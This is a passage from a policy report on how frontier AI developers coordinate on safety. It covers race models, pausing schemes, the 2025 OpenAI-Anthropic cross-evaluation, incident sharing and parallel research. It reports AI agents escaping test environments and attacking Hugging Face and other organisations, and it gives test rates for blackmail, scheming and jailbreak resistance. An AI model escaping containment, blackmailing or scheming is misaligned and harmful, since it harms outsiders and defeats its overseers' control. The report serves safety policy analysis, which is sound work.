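In the last three columns, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. With these values of µ and e, knowing everyone's capability makes them no safer than knowing only their own, and sometimes less safe. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has to give up most of its safety to stay ahead. With other values, full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge. If µ is 0.5 and e is 0.25, two teams that know only their own capabilities run a 73% risk, compared with 42% if they also know each other's.

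Averages also hide a large difference between races. In the row with two teams and e = 1, the leader is more than 1 ahead in a quarter of cases, and then it takes no risk at all. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied states that compete for a dangerous military technology and allowed for races in which the better performer doesn't always win. They found that races were usually more dangerous when a small lead had a larger effect on the chance of victory. They also found that news about rivals' capabilities could raise or lower risk, because states might learn that they were far apart and compete less, or that they were close and had more reason to cut corners. Several AI companies can sell similar products at the same time, so their race is probably less decisive than the one Armstrong and colleagues imagined.

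This problem matters to a shared body mostly when it handles unreleased AI models, since developers advertise the capabilities of released ones. The theoretical models of competition also cover only information about capability. A tester could therefore avoid most of the problem by telling the other members whether an AI model had met a safety threshold, but not how capable it was.

The model has one race with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster, so its percentages are not a forecast. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and any developer can have an accident along the way. In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, most of the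 agents ran on an internal research model.

### A scheme for pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for developers to slow down together in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
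4. Researchers analyse the capability, and the developers put safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme comes in four versions. Pausing can be voluntary, with public pressure as the only sanction. Developers can agree with each other in advance to pause under certain conditions. They can all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models fails its tests. Or the law can require the tests and the pause.

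Only the version with a common auditor requires something like a shared body. For an advance agreement, the companies need a trusted way to tell each other about a failure, which the FMF's information-sharing agreement might provide. In all four versions, a test result triggers the pause, so a leader can't call for one just because a rival is catching up. But a pause that covers everyone gives a developer a reason not to look too hard for dangerous capabilities in its own models, or not to report them. A common auditor or a penalty for hiding results would reduce that temptation.

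In its Charter, a statement of its principles, OpenAI makes a more radical promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. Felstead quoted this clause from the Charter in 2025. Keeping the promise would remove one competitor at the most dangerous moment, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend. However, OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and close enough to AGI, so rivals can't rely on the promise when they plan. The reported replies of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the proposal described next don't mention this kind of help.

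### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down, though not to stop training, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that, since about the summer, AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could cause catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believes that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

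His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives independent evaluators continuous, employee-like access to its systems. Developers in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators are meant to make the other promises verifiable. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings it disliked.

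The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei divided international cooperation into levels of difficulty. Governments could most easily ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, but Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to somewhat fast.

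Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He said it needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, whereas Amodei had asked for a waiver so that rivals could discuss limits on pace. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was also supportive. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) describes all three as endorsing "variations" of the plan, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed all of it. The one specific promise was to admit evaluators, which does not slow a company much.

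Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued that firms already have enough reason to be careful. His argument is reasonable where accidents are visible and the company responsible pays for them. A bank, for example, will drop a supplier whose model leaks its data. The argument is much weaker for rare disasters that mainly hurt outsiders, because market pressure comes too late and no court could collect the full damages.

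Other critics distrusted the proposal because it came from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race for market share produces bad outcomes, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that preserved the companies' current ranking would benefit the leader. This gives trailing companies a reason to refuse a slowdown unless they get something in return, though it doesn't make a slowdown wrong.

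### What developers did alone

Developers also slowed down without any agreement. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused both reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) and work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight.

In September, Infobae had remarked that the only thing Anthropic promised to do alone was to let others watch it. That changed on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next frontier model from November to January. The delay was meant to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety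 and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, it introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers a reason why acting alone might work, which he calls a "race to the top." In this race, a company shows that a careful practice is possible, and rivals copy it to keep up. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

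His evidence is anecdotal, but OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits the theory. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised. He also argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practice and one towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade if the safer practice is still inadequate.

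A delay is harder to copy than an evaluation programme because a company that delays can lose its place. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up almost half of it. The company may lose less time than that, since the delay applies to the start of training and it could catch up later. When the delay became public, Gangwar asked whether anyone else would slow down, which can't be known from one company's delay.

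Short delays therefore don't need a common body. Both companies also had their own reasons to act, since OpenAI had lost control of its agents and Anthropic's better security protects its own property. The third step of coordinated pausing, in which a failure at one company leads the others to pause related work, was missing in 2026. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, but each had to decide for itself what that meant. A longer slowdown would need at least a common trigger, a way to tell the other companies, and someone to check that they comply. Existing bodies and outside evaluators could provide these without merging.

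### Developers who stay out

The race model can also show how much an agreement achieves if one team refuses to join. Suppose three teams have known capabilities of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.6, and an enmity of 0.5. Without an agreement, the leader is 0.1 ahead of the second team, so its safety is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the second team promises not to overtake by cutting safety, the leader only has to worry about the third team, which is 0.4 behind. The leader's safety then rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%.

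The second team also gains from this. It loses the race either way, but the value of the outcome to it rises from 0.1 to 0.4. However, it could get almost 0.7 by secretly cutting its safety to just below 0.7 and winning, so the agreement needs an inspector. The agreement also works only if the third team, which is outside it, is well behind. If that team catches up to 1.9, the leader goes back to a safety of 0.2, the same as without the agreement.

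By Amodei's estimate, Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The extra year or two that he hopes for is at least as long as the whole lead, so American companies couldn't slow down that much and stay ahead if Chinese laboratories kept their present pace. But those laboratories may slow down too, because a slower frontier would leave them less to gain from adversarial distillation. Amodei also wants to maintain export controls, which make it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips.

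How a laggard would react is uncertain. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that a laggard holds back until it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. This restraint is less dependable between bitter rivals. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei's rivals backed his call to slow down, but the first reactions from Washington and Beijing were hostile. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

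Meta is a different kind of outsider because it already belongs to a shared body, the FMF. Membership doesn't oblige it to slow down with the others, but a US law could. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei as writing that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective method because it would include those unwilling to cooperate. The magazine objects that such rules would burden newcomers much more than established companies.

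Even a large lead cannot solve the problem posed by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If their developers are a year behind, their models will still eventually have the capabilities that made the leaders pause, and nobody can recall a model after its release. A pause could still be useful if the leaders spent it on defences, such as fixing the software flaws that open-weight models will later be able to find. It would do little against a danger if the only defence is keeping the model out of the wrong hands.

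An agreement could also give laggards a reason to join. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer, because each side does better by keeping it. If the prize for dominance is large, though, the deal works only when the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A shared body could similarly offer safety methods, tests and computing power to developers that accept limits on their most dangerous work. The FMF is badly placed to do this now, because it admits only companies that can already develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

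## Testing each other's models and sharing incidents

A company can discover dangers in a rival's model by testing it, or the rival can tell the company what went wrong. AI developers have tried both on a small scale since 2025.

### The cross-evaluation of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, an exchange known as a cross-evaluation. They published separate reports on 27 August. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which it compared with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models and compared them with the same four of its own. (o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.)

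The public could already use all six models. Each company accessed the other's models through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside the model, because with every filter on, a tester would often have learned only that the filter worked.

Anthropic mostly examined what the models did in difficult invented situations. A version of Claude without the usual refusals played the user in long conversations, and another copy of Claude scored the results. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed their instructions when a user tried to override them, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, or schemed.

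| Tester | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped, even with plans for terrorist attacks; o3 and Sonnet 4 were much more cautious |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) | A problem for every model except o3 |
| Anthropic | Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
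| Anthropic | Blackmail in a staged scenario | 9% of attempts for o3, 1% for o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks | Claude models scored below o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more answers |
| OpenAI | Scheming | Lowest rates for o3 and Sonnet 4 |

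Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", meaning badly at odds with what its developers intended. The percentages measure behaviour in situations that the testers built to provoke it, so they don't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

### Faults in the tests

OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on. The companies may have learned more about their tests than about their models.

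Anthropic built its testing software for Claude, then also ran it on OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations, most often by claiming to be using a tool but ending their turn without doing so. Bowman and colleagues blamed their own set-up, which gave the models instructions in an unfamiliar format. A team that tested only Claude would probably not have noticed this weakness in the set-up.

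OpenAI had a similar problem with its jailbreak test, which put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 variations. An automated grader decided whether the model had resisted. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide his prejudice against certain tenants, and Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants. The grader counted this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. After checking the answers by hand, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's own reasoning models.

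A test written to catch a known fault in one model tends to make other models look good. OpenAI tested how models handle contradictory instructions using conversations that its testers had developed against particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did slightly better than o3, and OpenAI said it had expected this for that reason. Anthropic likewise designed its staged scenarios around Claude's known problems. When a company says that its model beats its rivals on its own tests, the result may therefore be either more or less impressive than it looks.

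Even Anthropic's own methods gave conflicting results on misuse. Its main auditor rated o3 as good as or better than the Claude models, but a second auditor, which chose its own lines of attack and ran 50 times on each model, found no such advantage. This is further evidence for running several tests of the same behaviour, as long as somebody compares the results.

The exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release, because every model tested was already public. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time the reports came out. Anthropic couldn't use the models' private reasoning in its tests, and it left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with Anthropic's software.

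OpenAI and Anthropic drew different conclusions about repeating their tests of each other's models. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought standard software would make them easier still. Anthropic expected close coordination to remain a small part of its safety testing because of the logistical effort, and thought publishing test materials would help more developers with less work. That seems right for finished tests, but publishing a test doesn't bring in an outsider to look for what its designers missed.

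### Attempts to repeat it

Nicholas Carlini, one of Anthropic's testers, hoped cross-evaluation would become a "regular practice", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* (2025). But soon after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes.

The two companies later discussed another round of tests. The title of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published in September 2026, suggests that they came close to an agreement. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes a legally binding contract that would give each company API access to the other's commercial models and forbid it to keep the data, and says the talks were still under way. But Ehsan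 (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed a podcast's account that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. "Neared" fits Ehsan's version better. In either case, the plan covered only models already on sale, as the 2025 tests did.

Elon Musk proposed going further at a conference in Los Angeles that September. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies to let competitors test their models before release. He conceded the method might not be perfect but thought it would make finding problems far more likely. He said his rivals had not accepted the idea.

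Testing models before release could change decisions about the release, which the 2025 exercise could not, but it would be cumbersome. If nine companies all tested one another, they would need 36 contracts and 72 sets of tests for each round of models. A single independent tester would need nine contracts and nine sets of tests. An American developer worried that Chinese companies will copy its models is also unlikely to let them test an unreleased one.

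Cross-testing also creates awkward legal incentives. Musk said that a company that released a model after a rival had raised an alarm would face "enormous" liability. This could make companies take warnings seriously, but it also gives them a reason not to ask for any. Ehsan argues that voluntary cross-testing is probably unstable because only companies that join create written evidence against themselves. Rivals are also imperfect judges, since a competitor can gain from exaggerating a problem to delay another company's release, and two companies that depend on each other's approval can both gain from being lenient.

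Developers have since offered independent evaluators much deeper access than they gave each other. In November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have access to some unreleased models. Six METR employees are to have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Companies still do much of their safety testing internally, as Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

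Developers seem to find it easier to show an unreleased model to an independent evaluator than to a competitor, so independent testing is more practical than cross-evaluation for decisions about release. Rivals could still share their best tests with those evaluators, which would reveal faults like the ones in Anthropic's software and OpenAI's grader without giving either company the other's secrets.

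### What the Forum's members tell one another

Testing finds problems before they cause harm. When a developer discovers an attack or has an accident, it can also warn others, and the FMF's members agreed in March 2025 to do this for certain risks. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak
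- threats, such as a group trying to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help make biological weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks or act autonomously

Sharing is voluntary, and only the six members take part. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a member that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, including better evaluations, stronger safeguards and plans for handling incidents. For example, it may create training data to close a known safety gap, but it may not use the information to make its product more competitive.

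The FMF has published little about what its members share. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* listed security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The exchange had also helped the FMF prepare guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. In May, the FMF wrote that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it did not say how many warnings members had sent, how quickly they had sent them, or what any recipient had changed.

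According to press coverage, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared information about adversarial distillation through the FMF. Direct competitors can therefore use this channel to share sensitive information. But this kind of copying threatens their revenue, so the example is weak evidence that they would also report their own mistakes.

The content of a warning often has to stay secret, since a description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. The FMF could still publish statistics on the number of warnings in each category, the typical delay between discovery and warning, and the share of warnings that led a recipient to change something. Outsiders could then judge whether the exchange was useful.

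It also plans to try voluntary sharing with frontier companies that aren't members. This matters for weakest-link problems, since a developer outside the exchange may still have a weakness that all the members have fixed.

### The containment failures of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic's models also got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face. These failures are a good test of incident exchange because both companies already belonged to the FMF. The table's dates for OpenAI's attack and its discovery come from the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and those for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

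| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Claude models broke into three organisations |
| When it happened | 11–13 July 2026 | During tests dating back to April 2026 |
| When the developer knew | 20 July | By 30 July |
| When others learned of it | Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible; OpenAI published a detailed report on 26 August | Anthropic announced the breaches on 30 July |

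Anthropic's first failure came up to three months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic had briefly told OpenAI that models had reached real systems from a supposedly sealed test, OpenAI would have had a reason to check its own tests. The companies already had a shared body, the FMF, through which Anthropic could have sent this warning if it knew about the failure before July. In that case, a duty to report might have helped, but the FMF's voluntary agreement doesn't include one. If Anthropic found out only in July, better monitoring might have helped, but a better channel would not have.

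It is also unclear whether the agreement covers accidents like these. Its examples of vulnerabilities and threats mostly concern outsiders who attack a model, whereas these models got out through Anthropic's own misconfigured tests. The category for dangerous capabilities includes cyberattacks and autonomy, so a member could report what its model did, but no category clearly covers the more useful part of the warning, that a test environment had failed. In its May paper, the FMF recommended voluntary exchange of information about near misses and other early signs of trouble. It could add a category for failures of members' own containment.

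This detail matters because the capability was no surprise. Barry argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that cybersecurity benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. Another warning that models were good at hacking would probably have changed little, but a report that models had escaped a test, naming the precaution that failed, would have shown other developers what to check.

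Hugging Face also needed information about the intrusion, which it found in the week of 13 July, and it published what it knew on 16 July, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). It had more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, but not which model had been used. OpenAI worked out its own part four days later. If Hugging Face could have sent its records confidentially to every major developer, each could have searched its own logs for matching activity. An exchange limited to six developers does not give the victim of an accident this way to reach them.

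The public notices listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* all predate the July attack, so we can't tell from them whether its exchange carried a warning that summer. The clearest sign that any warning had an effect came from public news. ITPro reported that the Hugging Face breach "sparked a wave of admissions" of similar problems, including one that involved an Australian government website. Anthropic's announcement came ten days after OpenAI identified its agents. If the publicity led companies to re-examine old tests, open disclosure partly served the purpose of a private exchange, but only after outsiders had been harmed.

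### One evaluator for several developers

METR now works with both companies. It investigated the attack on Hugging Face alongside Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and then began to look into Anthropic's breaches, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator that works with several developers can notice when one is about to repeat another's mistake. If its contracts let it share what it learns, it can warn that developer without the companies having to speak to each other.

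But a shared evaluator can repeat the same mistake on every developer's models. Suppose six developers' models share a dangerous behaviour and any evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it. If one evaluator tests all six models with the same methods, there is a 20% chance that nobody finds the problem. If three evaluators work independently and tell all six developers what they find, the chance falls to 0.8%. The real improvement would be smaller, because evaluators read the same papers and use many of the same tools. The improvement would also largely disappear if each evaluator told only its own clients.

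A faulty test environment is a more immediate danger. If one contractor builds the environment for several developers and leaves the same route to the internet open each time, all their models can escape in the same way. A shared contractor can also repair the fault for every client at once, but for this to work, its contracts need to require it to tell all of them when an environment fails. A different firm should also check each environment before use.

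Pooling warnings makes more sense than pooling testing, because one channel can reach everyone and using several evaluators reduces the risk that all of them miss the same problem.

### Trade secrets and under-reporting

Any of these arrangements can reveal secrets. A tester learns where a model's safeguards fail, and Ehsan notes that the answers the tester collects could also be used to train a cheaper copy. To limit this risk, the plan for a second cross-evaluation forbade the companies to keep each other's data. Compliance is hard to check, because engineers can remember what they saw even if they delete the files.

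An independent tester has less to gain from the information than a competing developer would. Anthropic can also ask METR to black out information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as users' data and the design of the models. These arrangements protect secrets only if the tester is independent. In an open letter described by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

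Under-reporting is harder to prevent, because a company that reports an accident bears most of the cost while its rivals get most of the benefit. Suppose a report costs the company that files it $2 million in legal risk and bad publicity and saves each of five rivals $1 million. The six companies together gain $3 million, but the one that reports loses $2 million. If all six file one report each, every company gains $3 million, but a company that stays silent while the others report gains $5 million.

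Sharing incidents can expose a company to legal and competitive risks. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company that expects such a lawsuit has a reason to put less in writing. The FMF warned in May that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Competition law also limits what rivals may tell each other.

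The simplest remedy is confidential reporting, in which the host removes the company's name and any identifying details before passing the warning on. In the example above, if this cut the cost of a report from $2 million to $500,000, a silent company would gain only $500,000 more than an honest one. But in a group of six, members could easily guess who had sent a report about a famous accident or about a model that only one company could have built.

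Legal protection can further reduce the risk of reporting. A law could bar courts and regulators from using a voluntary report as evidence against the company that sent it, while leaving them free to punish the accident if they learn of it in another way. The FMF recommends that sharing information should not in itself trigger a duty to report to government. This is sensible for near misses, but a company shouldn't be able to hide a serious accident by describing it to its rivals in confidence. Companies should have to report serious accidents to a public authority, and Sam Altman has supported a formal process for this, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*.

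People who report incidents also have to trust whoever receives the reports. American pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and can't take away their licences. The FMF is neutral between its members, but they fund it and fill its board. This may make members more willing to share secrets with the FMF, but it also makes it harder for the FMF to confront a member that never reports anything.

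None of these remedies reveals that a company has stayed silent. Embedded evaluators could help, because they can look at incident records and talk to staff. If their contracts allowed it, they could compare the accidents they find with the warnings the company sent, and tell the host about any missing warnings.

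## The value of several independent research programmes

Warnings and finished tests become more useful as more developers have them. But for unsolved problems, nobody knows which approach will work, and merging research programmes can do harm because one organisation usually pursues fewer ideas than several would. Merging can also take away a company's reason to be first, since a discovery brings little advantage if every rival receives it on the same day.

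### The odds of finding a method

Suppose five developers each search for a dependable way to detect deception in a model, and one success is enough for all of them. Each has a 20% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance of at least one success is 67%. A merged programme that pursued a single approach would do as well only if combining the five budgets raised that approach's chance of success from 20% to 67%.

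Real programmes are not fully independent. Developers build similar models, read the same papers and hire one another's researchers, so an obstacle that stops one team may stop them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five succeed or fail together, with the original 20% chance of success, and a 50% chance that their results are independent. The chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 67%, or 44%. A merged programme would then need a 44% chance of success to match the five, which is still more than double the chance for a single programme.

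The table gives the chance of at least one success for different numbers of programmes. Each figure is also the success rate a single merged programme would need to match that many separate programmes.

| Programmes | All independent | 50% chance of a shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% |
| 4 | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 44% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% |

Each extra programme adds less than the one before. Lenfle (2011) reports in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, concluded that the benefit drops quickly after three or four parallel attempts. Merging ten programmes into five would therefore do much less harm than merging five into one.

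A merged body could also run five approaches itself, but they might become more alike. Scherer (2011) points out in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that an organisation running parallel trials may favour certain broad technical approaches, so that the trials tend to succeed or fail together. If a merger raised the chance that the five outcomes were linked in this way from 50% to 80%, the chance of at least one success would fall from 44% to 29%. To offset this, better staff and equipment would have to raise each approach's chance of success from 20% to about 33%. That might be possible if the separate teams were very short of people or computing power, but better administration alone would be unlikely to achieve it.

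### Nelson's case for parallel research

The RAND economist Richard Nelson made the classic case for funding several parallel projects with the same goal in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959). He recommended this most strongly when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the finished system.

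Nelson illustrated the idea in 1961 with a new fighter aircraft, an example that Scherer goes through in detail. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the test reveals a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months of development. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and develop a good one if the tests reveal any. The last column of the table adds $1 million for every month until the aircraft is ready, which is what Nelson assumed delay would cost.

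| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

The second prototype saves both time and money, because it cuts the chance of having to develop a poor design from 60% to 36%. Three prototypes are best when delay is counted along with spending. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts."

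Scherer objects mainly that Nelson ignored the cheaper plan of trying the designs one after another. If the Air Force builds up to three prototypes in turn, moving to the next only when the last one is poor, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the total is $146.1 million, which is more than for building three prototypes at once. In this example, parallel work is better if a month's delay costs more than about $500,000.

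Urgency is a large part of the case for parallel research. If safety researchers had decades, they could try one idea thoroughly, learn from its failure and move on to the next. They have much less time if Amodei is right that AI systems are already speeding up the development of their successors. Much of the benefit from safety research also goes to others, and Scherer argues that in such cases society should want more parallel attempts than profit-seeking firms would choose.

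Nelson's condition about cheap prototypes is harder to meet. A few researchers can try out a detection method on a small model, but testing whether it works on a frontier model requires access to one and a lot of computing power. That is a reason to keep programmes separate early and share facilities later. Suppose each approach has an independent 20% chance of working, an early study that reliably shows whether it will work costs $2 million, and a full-scale trial costs $50 million. One study and one trial would cost $52 million and have a 20% chance of success, while five studies and one trial would cost $60 million and have a 67% chance. Early results in AI are rarely so reliable, so a sensible funder would take two or three approaches to the later stage, but it is still much cheaper to test several approaches early on.

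### How researchers divide themselves between ideas

Five programmes provide little variety if they all pursue the same idea. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked how a scientific community should distribute its members between rival methods. If every scientist picks the most promising method, they all pick the same one, even when the community would do better if some worked on the alternative.

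In an example with invented numbers, ten researchers can each work on approach A or approach B. Each of the first five on A adds 10 percentage points to its chance of success, and each of the first five on B adds 6. Beyond five, extra researchers on an approach add nothing. If all ten choose A, the chance of success is 50%. If they split evenly, A has a 50% chance and B has 30%, so the chance that at least one works is 65% if their outcomes are independent.

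Suppose the researchers care about credit, and that each person on a successful approach is equally likely to get it. With ten people on A, each has a 5% chance of credit. The first person to move to B would have a 6% chance, so moving is worthwhile. A second person would also gain by moving, but a third would not. With eight on A and two on B, the chance of success is 56%. By seeking credit, the researchers have moved closer to the best division without anyone planning it. Kitcher likewise concluded that scientists with selfish motives may serve their community better than scientists who only want the truth.

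His argument leaves open whether to merge. A research director who knew the odds could do better than the ambitious researchers by ordering the even split, but would do worse than them by sending everyone to the favourite. In practice a director knows the odds only roughly and has to defend every unpopular project at budget time, so sending everyone to the favourite seems more likely unless the body's rules protect minority approaches.

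### When scientists hear too much too soon

Communication among researchers can also reduce the variety of methods they use. The philosopher Zollman studied this in 2007 with a computer model in which scientists repeatedly chose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. They updated their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they were in contact with, then used whichever method looked better. Communities whose members knew less about one another's results settled on the better method more often, though they took longer.

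Early bad luck explains this result. Suppose a new method works in 60% of trials and the old one in 50%, and a team drops the new method if it works in four or fewer of the team's first ten trials. This happens 17% of the time, so if one team reports first and four others follow its lead, there is a 17% chance that all five give up the better method. If every team finishes its own ten trials before hearing from the others, that chance is about 0.01%.

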